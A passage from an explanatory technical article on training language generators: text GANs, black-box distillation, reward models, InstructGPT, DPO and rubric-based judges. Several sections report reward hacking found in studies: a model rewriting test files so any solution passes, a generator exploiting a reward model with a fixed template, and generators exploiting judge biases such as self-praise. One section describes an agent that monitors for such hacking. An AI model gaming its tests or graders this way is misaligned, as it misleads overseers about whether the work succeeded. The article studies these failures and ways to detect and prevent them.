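| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| Best of three later GANs | 6.91 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

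The last generator is useless because it writes the same sequence over and over. Caccia and colleagues therefore sampled from each generator at many temperatures and plotted quality against variety. One generator is clearly better than another if it has higher quality at every level of variety.

The researchers combined improvements from several papers into their own GAN and tried 300 combinations of settings, but gave likelihood training only a sixth as many trials. Likelihood training still did better on news text across the range of temperatures. At a temperature of 0.8, for instance, it scored 0.32 on a five-word version of BLEU, compared with 0.27 for LeakGAN, one of the stronger GANs. Its output was also more varied, scoring 0.41 to LeakGAN's 0.51 on Self-BLEU, which measures how much generated sentences resemble one another.

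BLEU is a poor measure of quality here, because Caccia and colleagues found that a generator could match the BLEU score of real news while writing incoherent sentences. But their conclusion does not depend on BLEU. Likelihood training also did better when they measured how probable the generated text was under a language model and how well a new language model trained on the generated text predicted human text.

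The generator's entropy fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The best GANs had small learning rates and long likelihood pretraining, which suggests that they did well by staying close to the pretrained model. A lower temperature would also produce MaskGAN's combination of better ratings and fewer distinct phrases. Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias was a smaller problem than the difficulty of training a text GAN.

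*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) made the same kind of comparison and considerably narrowed the gap. Its GAN scored slightly better than a likelihood-trained model on one measure of overall similarity to human text, but the likelihood-trained model's samples appeared more varied on another measure.

### Imitating a teacher through its text alone

Discriminators came back into use as a way to imitate commercial models whose owners sell access to the text but not the probabilities. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and the students were Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The discriminator was a copy of the student with an added output for the score.

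For each prompt, the discriminator gives a score s_T to the teacher's answer and a score s_S to one of the student's. Its loss is −log σ(s_T − s_S), where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. Minimising this loss pushes the teacher's score above the student's. The ideal score is again the log of the teacher's probability for an answer minus the log of the student's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group's mean score.

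Training used about 200,000 prompts from a public chat data set. In the first pass, the student learned to imitate the teacher's answers with the likelihood loss, while the discriminator learned to tell the two models' text apart. Two passes of adversarial training followed, with eight student answers per prompt. For evaluation, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each of 500 test prompts, then graded that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. In the table, a score of 50 means the two grades were equal.

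| Student | Before distillation | Likelihood training on teacher's answers | GAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The teacher scored 51.7, so by this measure the largest student had caught up. But its answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 after likelihood training. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, so length may account for some of the gain. The extra length also means the student had not matched the teacher's distribution, since length alone would help identify which model wrote an answer. Human evaluation supports a real improvement. Annotators preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost all comparisons and preferred the alternative less than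 30% of the time.

Chi and colleagues also tried freezing the discriminator after training it on the student's early output. After about 300 steps, the student's answers were getting longer, and they eventually reached 1,300 tokens. We would expect this from the three-text example, because GAD's KL penalty is weak, with a weight of only 0.001. Updating the discriminator throughout training avoided the problem.

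Balancing the student and the discriminator is still difficult. GAD scored 50.8 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. Skipping the student's initial imitation of the teacher lowered the score to 49.7, and skipping the discriminator's initial training lowered it to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from likelihood training alone. Using a discriminator larger than the student also lowered the scores, by 1.1 points for the 3-billion-parameter student and 0.3 for the 7-billion one.

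### Keeping old comparisons

If the discriminator is retrained only on the student's latest answers, it no longer trains on errors the student has stopped making and may fail to penalize them when they return. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) therefore fills half of each discriminator batch with earlier comparisons, drawn from roughly the last 16 steps. The student still trains only on fresh answers.

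This changes the ideal score, because a mixture of the student's current and past distributions replaces the current one. In Ma and colleagues' example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student does the reverse. The two ideal scores differ by log 16, or 2.77. If the student recently gave each answer half the time, the mixture is 35% A and 65% B, and the difference shrinks to 2.01. With only these two answers, though, GRPO would cancel the change when it divides by the standard deviation. The pool affects the student only when it changes the order or relative spacing of three or more scores.

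The mixture can also make the student overshoot. Suppose the student has reached the teacher's 80% while the pool still contains equal numbers of A and B. The ideal score for A is then 0.77 higher than for B, so the next update pushes the student past the teacher. A small pool limits the overshoot because it soon fills with recent answers.

Ma and colleagues tested the change on two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with three judge models. Averaged over four sets of prompts, it beat GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points. It scored higher than GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, though Ma and colleagues point out that these are not independent tests.

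Their experiments also provide a separate check on GAD. It beat likelihood training by 1.1 to 2.4 points for the Llama student, but for the Qwen student the gain was 0.1, 0.5 or 1.9 points, depending on which of the three judges scored it. In one monitored run, GAD's discriminator still ranked the teacher's answer above the student's in 89% of fresh comparisons on average. The student was therefore still clearly distinguishable from its teacher, and the theoretical endpoint is a poor guide to what this amount of training achieves.

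### Adding a correctness check

A discriminator can reward an answer for resembling human work even when the answer is wrong. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a discriminator with a program that checks answers. Its method, VARL, multiplies the result of the check, 0 or 1, by the discriminator's score, D. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 however human it looks, and the discriminator only needs to compare human examples with generated answers that pass the check. VARL uses D instead of the log-odds because D stays between 0 and 1.

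In one experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model learned bug fixing from 22,000 human corrections. VARL raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 50% to 65%. Training on the tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the model often rewrote the whole program, despite instructions not to. With VARL, its edits closely matched human edits in size. Training on the discriminator alone also kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy.

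Another experiment deliberately used a flawed check. A three-billion-parameter model had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code and return its solution with the test file, which it could alter so that any solution passed. When the flawed check was the only reward, the model altered the tests in more than 96% of its answers, even with a KL penalty. VARL reduced that share to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%.

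About 10% of the example solutions also altered the tests, so an ideal discriminator would not eliminate the behaviour. If half of the generator's passing answers altered the tests, D would be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, for those answers and 0.64 for honest ones. If only 10% did, D would be 0.5 for both. Matching the examples therefore doesn't explain why the observed share was as low as 1%. The discriminator also needs mostly honest examples to discourage altering the tests.

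Damani and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write stories. In place of the correctness check, they used a language model's judgment of whether each story was better than a human one. A different judge preferred VARL's stories to human ones 22% of the time, up from 2% before training. Training on the preference alone did marginally better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human mix.

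When the discriminator read the full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the generator's stories alternated between long and short. Damani and colleagues had another model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and gave the discriminator only the summaries. Training became more stable, but with this method developers must choose in advance which qualities of human stories to imitate.

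### What changed after 2019

Early text GANs started from small networks trained on a single data set. Newer generators already write fluently, and their discriminators can start from the same pretrained models. Most early work also generated text without a prompt, whereas GAD and VARL compare several answers to the same prompt, which removes score differences caused by the prompt.

These differences make it risky to apply the 2018 result to current models, but the newer experiments do not overturn it. Chi and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.8 and did not measure variety on real prompts. Ma and colleagues always took the most probable token, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero. This rules out one of the old explanations, that a GAD student beats a likelihood-trained one merely by sampling at a lower effective temperature. But they generated only one answer per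 prompt, so their test cannot measure how much variety the students lost.

Damani and colleagues' experiment on stories, which measured both quality and variety, is the closest of the newer experiments to the old comparison. Training on the discriminator alone produced a mix of stories closer to that of human writers than likelihood training did, and judges preferred its stories slightly more often. The likelihood-trained model often lost coherence or fell into loops. Both faults depend strongly on sampling settings, and the main comparison did not vary the temperature, so a better temperature might have narrowed the gap.

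## Scorers trained on human preferences

A reward model predicts which of two texts people would prefer. To train one, developers show people several answers to the same prompt and use their choices as training data. A discriminator rewards text for resembling human writing, including its faults, whereas a reward model can give its highest scores to text that is better than most people write.

### From comparisons to scores

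Most reward models use an equation that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each text has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers text w to text l depends only on the difference between their scores:

```
P(w preferred to l) = exp(r_w) / ( exp(r_w) + exp(r_l) ) = σ(r_w − r_l)
```

Training minimises −log σ(r_w − r_l), averaged over the comparisons, where r_w is the score of the text the person chose and r_l is the score of the other text. GAD trains its discriminator with the same loss, but always uses the teacher's answer as the chosen text.

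| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring text | Loss if the person chose it | Loss if the person chose the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each training step pushes the chosen text's score up and the other's down, in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the person's choice. When the two scores differ by 1, this factor is 0.27 if the person chose the higher-scoring text and 0.73 if they chose the lower-scoring one.

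The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. The original layer turns an internal representation of the text into next-token probabilities, while the new one turns it into a single number, the score. For a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the representation is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that fitting only these weights amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' representations. In practice, training usually adjusts the rest of the network too.

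In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked people to rate text from 1 to 10, which would seem to provide more information than asking them to choose between texts. But good labellers often used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted during training as they got used to the generator's changing output.

### What the comparisons leave undetermined

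Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, and the amount added could differ from prompt to prompt. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore don't determine whether an answer that scores 3 on one prompt is better than an answer that scores 2 on another. This does little harm in training, because the optimum under a KL penalty depends only on score differences within a prompt, and GRPO subtracts the mean score of each group of answers. It matters more if a developer uses one cut-off score to filter answers to many prompts.

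The equation also restricts which preferences the scores can represent. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each gap in score is about 1. The gap between A and C is then about 2, so the model must predict that people prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they actually choose A over C only half the time, no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

A single score per text also averages over people who disagree. Suppose 60% of people firmly prefer a brief answer and 40% just as firmly prefer a detailed one. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. It would be the same if everyone were nearly indifferent and picked the brief answer 60% of the time. Training can then make the generator produce the majority's choice almost every time. If the reference model writes the two answers equally often, the optimal generator at β = 0.1 writes the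 brief one 98% of the time. At β = 1 it would do so 60% of the time, matching the split.

Liu, Shi and Sun describe one remedy, which is to multiply the score gap by a number that represents each labeller's reliability. At a gap of 1, a labeller with a multiplier of 2 picks the better text 88% of the time, and one with a multiplier of 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. The multiplier accounts for careless labellers but not for labellers who want different things. Other methods give each labeller or group its own scores. Developers must then decide whose preferences the generator should serve, which Liu, Shi and Sun consider harder than fitting a richer model.

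### GPT-2 learns to copy

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two of their four tasks, the generator continued passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, and the scorer was trained on their choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, extended from two options to four.

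With a scorer trained on 5,000 of these choices, the generator produced continuations that labellers preferred to the original model's in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Labellers also preferred its cheerful continuations 77% of the time to those of a generator trained on scores from an Amazon review sentiment classifier. Four times as many labels brought no further improvement.

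The other two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and news articles, with 60,000 labels for each. Labellers preferred the trained generator's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But the generator had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Labellers also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the generator's summary for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

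Copying kept the summaries truthful. Ziegler and colleagues judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a likelihood-trained model. But they suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy, and the instructions had not told labellers to penalize copying. When picking one summary out of four, two researchers agreed about 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed less than half the time.

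One accident showed how closely a generator follows the score it is trained on. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward but still kept the generator's output close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so with the sign reversed, the generator learned to write only explicit text, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

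### Better labels for summaries

Stiennon and colleagues blamed the copying largely on the labels and changed how they collected them. The earlier project had gathered labels for summarisation while the generator trained, which made quality hard to check. Stiennon's team sent labellers large batches, trained them with detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with researchers about which of two summaries was better 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

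The final data set had 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Labellers preferred the summaries of a score-trained generator with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a likelihood-trained model ten times as large. Summary length accounted for about a third of the difference between the two training methods at 6.7 billion parameters.

The reward model had learned more than surface features. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It also generalized to news summaries, which it had not been trained on. Its choices matched labellers' 66.5% of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

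Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equally expensive set of high-quality written summaries and train on those with the likelihood loss, so the experiment doesn't show that comparisons are the best use of labellers' time.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" uses a KL penalty partly to keep the generator's text similar to the text the reward model was trained on. It also tests the effect of weakening the penalty, by training generators against an earlier reward model with penalties of various strengths. Labellers liked the results of light training, but with heavier training the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

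One of these generators reached a KL divergence of 250 from its starting model, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had held theirs to 10 for cheerful continuations. Nearly all of its published samples follow the same template. Somebody "stubbornly postponees" something despite a reasonable compromise, then come three question marks, a list of harms and a rude demand for change that ends in "pls halp". The generator used this template for posts about a broken fridge, an unpaid share of the rent and a wish to take up gymnastics. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, but in a style that scored well with the reward model and that no labeller would have chosen.

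### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) moved from summaries to a wide range of requests. Most of their prompts came from users of OpenAI's models, and only about 4% asked for a summary. A team of 40 contractors supplied the labels.

GPT-3 first learned by likelihood training on answers that the contractors wrote to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several generated answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and these rankings trained the reward model. (Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons.) Finally, PPO trained the generator against the reward model on 31,000 prompts that needed no labels.

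Labellers preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. However, GPT-3 had only learned to continue text from the internet, so much of the difference may come from learning to follow instructions at all. Comparing InstructGPT with a model trained only on the contractors' written answers shows the effect of the preference stage more clearly, and InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time.

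On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but it was no less biased on two standard tests. Preference training lowered performance on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in likelihood updates on GPT-3's original training text greatly reduced these drops.

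In all three projects, the generator may have learned the tastes of the people who then graded it. The Reddit copying shows that this can happen. Ouyang and colleagues checked by recruiting labellers who had supplied no training data, and these labellers preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original ones did. The gain therefore probably didn't depend on the quirks of individual labellers, but this doesn't show that the wider public would agree. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

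### Direct preference optimisation

The pipeline above needs a reward model, fresh samples from the generator and, with PPO, a value function. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train the generator on the comparisons themselves. The method, DPO, starts from the optimum under a KL penalty and solves for the score:

```
p*(y)     = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z
r(y)      = β log( p*(y) / p_ref(y) ) + β log Z
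r_w − r_l = β [ log( p*(w) / p_ref(w) ) − log( p*(l) / p_ref(l) ) ]
```

Z would be impossible to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the last line. The Bradley-Terry equation needs only that difference. Substituting the difference into the loss, with the generator p in place of p*, gives an objective that contains no separate scorer:

```
loss = −log σ( β [ log( p(w) / p_ref(w) ) − log( p(l) / p_ref(l) ) ] )
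```

Each update is a likelihood step on the preferred answer minus a likelihood step on the rejected one, multiplied by β and by 1 minus the predicted probability of the person's choice. Pairs that the generator already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect.

Suppose β = 0.1 and both answers are 50 tokens long. The quantity in square brackets must then reach 10 for the predicted preference to be 73%. It reaches 10 if each token of the preferred answer is about 10.5% more probable than under the reference model and each token of the rejected answer is about 9.5% less probable, because small changes add up over 100 tokens.

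DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. If both answers start at a probability of 0.2, and training moves the preferred one to 0.1 and the rejected one to 0.01, the loss falls. The 0.29 of probability they lose goes to answers that nobody compared, which may be better or worse than either. Reinforcement learning would sample and score some of those answers, whereas DPO trains only on a fixed set of compared answers.

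*Direct Preference Optimization* reports that DPO performs similarly to PPO or better, with almost no tuning, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says it is also more stable. Liu, Shi and Sun conclude that neither approach is always better. An explicit reward model can work better when comparisons are scarce or the Bradley-Terry assumptions fail. DPO is most attractive when the generator is flexible enough to represent people's preferences well.

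### The generator as its own reward model

After DPO, the quantity β log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) is itself a score, called an implicit reward. Like an ordinary, explicit reward model, it can be tested on how well it ranks answers from comparisons outside the training set. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models, with the same comparisons and the same loss. The table shows the share of pairs each ranked correctly after training on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat comparisons. Guessing would score 0.5.

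| Test comparisons | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |

The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones on chat, especially on new pairs in the original wording, but better on unfamiliar subjects. When trained on mathematics instead, both kinds scored 0.97 on new pairs of the same sort. On mathematics comparisons from another source, the explicit models scored 0.988 and the implicit ones 0.515, barely above chance.

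Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to how each kind of score is trained. Suppose the answers are single words, people prefer "Yes" to "No", and training adjusts only the final layer. With an implicit reward, a training step raises the model's raw output for "Yes" and lowers it for "No", but doesn't change it for "Sure" or "Nope", so the implicit scores of those two words remain tied. An explicit model computes its score from the internal representation of the whole answer. If the representation of "Sure" resembles that of "Yes", raising the score for "Yes" also raises the score for "Sure".

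With longer answers, the implicit score can reverse a preference instead of only producing a tie, because making one wording more probable can take probability from another wording with the same meaning. In one experiment, the training answers expressed agreement or disagreement with a statement, and the experiment assumed that people always preferred agreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models only about 2% of the time. This test used four hand-written answers of each type, and the gap on real chat data is much smaller.

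A rival explanation is that an implicit reward model is harder to train because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit one, but never generated one. Its score depends on how much an answer's probability has risen relative to the reference model. A correct route whose probability rises from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁹ therefore gets a positive score, although the model will still almost never produce it.

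These tests measure ranking, not how well a DPO-trained generator writes. They suggest one reason it might write worse than a generator trained against an explicit reward model: some of what it learned is about the wording of the preferred answers rather than their meaning.

### Marking individual tokens

One objection from 2020 was that this line of work combines two separable ideas, a model that predicts human preferences and reinforcement learning on a score for the whole text. The score could come from anything, and the predictions could serve other purposes. Methods covered earlier show that the two ideas can be separated. MIXER used reinforcement learning without human preferences, best-of-n uses a reward model without reinforcement learning, and DPO learns from preferences without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

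The objection also extends to whether people need to judge whole texts at all. A labeller who rejects a summary because of one invented fact can often see exactly which words are wrong. The usual method records only which of two summaries the labeller prefers, trains a reward model to predict that choice, and then needs many samples to identify the words responsible. It might be simpler for labellers to mark the wrong words and for training to make those words less probable in that context. Ziegler and colleagues had similarly suggested asking people to describe or correct a problem, since two people who disagree about the worst fault in a summary may still agree that each has found a real one.

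Later work on token-level scores partly supports the objection. Thinking Machines Lab's results with on-policy distillation show that scoring each token separately can work. But those scores came from a stronger model that supplied a probability for every token. A person could mark only a few tokens, and marking one as wrong does not indicate which token should replace it.

The distillation experiments also suggest that people might mark the wrong tokens. In the ice-cube example, the teacher mainly penalized the start of the mistaken reasoning, whereas a reader would probably notice the wrong final answer first. Penalizing text after a mistake may not teach a generator to recover from it, as Jiang and colleagues argued about prefix failure.

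Some faults in a summary, such as leaving out the main point of a post, are not errors in any particular word. Labellers in the Reddit experiments rated summaries separately for accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important points, and the generators trained on human feedback improved most on coverage.

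## Language models as judges applying written criteria

A reward model stores people's preferences in its parameters, where nobody can read them. Developers can instead write a list of criteria for a good answer, called a rubric, and prompt a language model, called a judge, to grade each answer against it. The judge is usually a general-purpose model with no special training for the task.

### Grades, comparisons and checklists

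The simplest judge reads a prompt and an answer and returns a grade from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1. These grades are coarse, so answers of different quality can get the same grade. GRPO then has no difference to learn from.

A judge can also read two answers and pick the better one. In *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Liang, Li and colleagues note that comparisons give more consistent rankings, because the judge doesn't have to decide what each score means. But training needs one number per answer. If that number is the answer's share of wins against the others in its group, the judge must make 28 comparisons for eight answers and 120 for sixteen. Comparing every answer with the same human-written one, as Damani and colleagues did for stories, takes only one comparison per answer.

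With a checklist, the judge marks each item as met or not met, and a program computes the score:

```
score = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items
```

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that checking an answer against a known solution is the special case of grading with a one-item checklist. They also tested having the judge read the whole checklist but return a single grade. This method did best overall in their experiments and removes the need to tune item weights, but a developer can no longer see which items produced the score.

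### From fixed principles to a rubric for each prompt

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) traces rubric rewards back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Constitutional AI used one fixed list of principles for all prompts. A language model compared pairs of answers according to these principles, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness in the training data for a reward model. Rubric rewards usually skip the reward model and use different criteria for each prompt.

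Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI had a language model write 7 to 20 rubric items for each medical or scientific prompt, based on a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini then judged the answers of a seven-billion-parameter generator. The table shows results on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. All the rubric rows use the hybrid method.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
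| --- | --- |
| Likelihood training on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Single grade | 23.9% |
| Single grade, with a reference answer shown to the judge | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperforms grading against a reference answer, but the difference on HealthBench is only 0.3 points. A reference answer improved the score with or without a rubric. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so it may favour generators trained with rubrics. Better evidence comes from a multiple-choice science test, where rubric training improved accuracy by up to a relative 7% over training on a single grade. Using one generic list of criteria for every prompt did worse than using specific rubrics.

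A developer who notices a fault in the generator's answers can add an item about it to the rubric, whereas correcting a reward model usually means collecting new comparisons. The main cost is running a large model on every answer. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 for 50 training steps with a small commercial judge, or roughly a tenth of a cent per answer. Larger judges cost more and slow training down, which led Liang and colleagues to train a scorer with only 150 million parameters. Cheaper judges also make more mistakes. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with the majority vote of three of the strongest models available, GPT-4o-mini disagreed on 17% of medical items and 24% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B, a more expensive judge, disagreed on about 8% of each.

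### A judge and a reward model compared on greetings

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, compared a language model judge with a trained reward model. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Chinese greetings for festivals and other occasions. The reward model learned from 7,896 pairs of greetings. Language models had chosen the better greeting in each pair after arguing for and against it, so the comparison did not include a reward model trained on human preferences. The judge returned 1 for a good greeting and 0 for a bad one. To improve the judge's prompt, one model wrote bad greetings that were hard to recognise as bad, and another analysed the judge's mistakes.

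Human evaluators rated each greeting from 1 to 3 on five qualities. Language quality and creativity each counted for 30% of the total, emotional resonance and cultural appropriateness for 15% each, and richness of content for 10%. A greeting was acceptable if its weighted average was at least 2, so a strength in one quality can make up for a serious weakness in another. For example, a greeting rated 3 for language quality, 1 for creativity and 2 for everything else averages exactly 2 and passes.

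| Training | Acceptable, common occasions | Acceptable, other occasions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Likelihood training only | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Judge only | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Likelihood training, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Likelihood training, then judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge gives better results, but the best generator trained with the judge scored only 0.4 and 1.2 points higher than the best one trained with the reward model. Sampling error could easily explain gaps this small, even with 2,000 greetings per generator. When both methods started from likelihood training, the reward model did slightly better. The judge's clearer advantage was that it worked without likelihood training, whereas training with the reward model alone did not converge.

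### Meeting the wording of an item

Suppose a user asks whether her mother, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The generator answers: "No. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. Ask her pharmacist what to take instead." The table applies an invented rubric to this answer, using the weights Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential, important, optional and pitfall items.

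| Item | Weight | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin | 1.0 | Yes |
| Names a safer painkiller and states its daily limit | 0.7 | No |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids recommending ibuprofen | 0.9 | Yes |

The items met have a total weight of 2.2 out of 2.9, so the score is 0.76.

Suppose the generator instead writes, "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin, but plenty of people take both without trouble. A pharmacist can tell you more." This answer also scores 0.76, because it states the risk and never recommends ibuprofen. Those two items are meant to keep the mother from taking the drug, but this answer could reassure her daughter that it is safe. The judge applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric has no item against playing down the risk.

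If the generator adds "Paracetamol is safer within its daily limit", an unreliable judge may also mark the second item as met, although the answer doesn't state the limit. The misleading answer then scores 1.0, and training will favour it over the better one.

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all disagreed. In 36% of these cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in the remaining 29%, it accepted content that was only related to the criterion. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical prompts, the stronger models rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

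The better judge did not make up for gaps in the rubrics. After the generator was trained with it on medical prompts, the three stronger models preferred the trained generator's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained generator's answers were more complete, but they were also much longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, while 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. No people compared the answers, so the finding that quality fell also depends on language models' judgment. HealthBench scores kept rising during this run, but its rubrics also mostly reward inclusion.

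### Adding a known bias to the judge

It is hard to study a judge's biases during training because nobody can observe true quality directly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

```
judge's score = true quality + bias + noise
```

One study defines reward hacking as training in which the part of the score due to the judge's bias rises on average while average true quality stays level or falls. To make bias observable, the researchers added a known one. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. The generator trained on the total, while the researchers tracked the two parts separately. The rubric score without the bonus still includes the first judge's own biases, so it only approximates true quality.

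Wang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction following and on health questions. Across eight separate runs, they added a bonus for particular words, blessings, self-praise or a fixed format. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six runs. It did not learn to exploit the bonus for blessings in instruction following or for the fixed format in health answers, which Wang and colleagues suggest were too rare for the model to discover in time.

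*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes reward hacking as starting late in training, but in these runs, when it started depended heavily on the bias. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in successful answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
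| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, hacking began earlier for features more closely associated with success. This may be because ordinary training reinforces such features along with the good answers that contain them. Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern held when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus in representative runs. Once hacking had begun, it grew more slowly for the fixed format than for the other features. The model was also worst at producing this feature on request, succeeding 66% of the time compared with at least 95% for the others.

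The self-praise bonus did the most damage, lowering the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4. The score still rose slightly, to 43.2 and 44.4, with the other two biases that the generator exploited on health questions.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to detect when hacking began. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores from each training step, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late answers to find a feature that had become more common, then searched the steps between them for the point where the change began. The best version was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because it placed the gradual rise of the fixed format 82 steps late. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Hacking occurred in all six, so the comparison doesn't show how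 often the agent would raise a false alarm.

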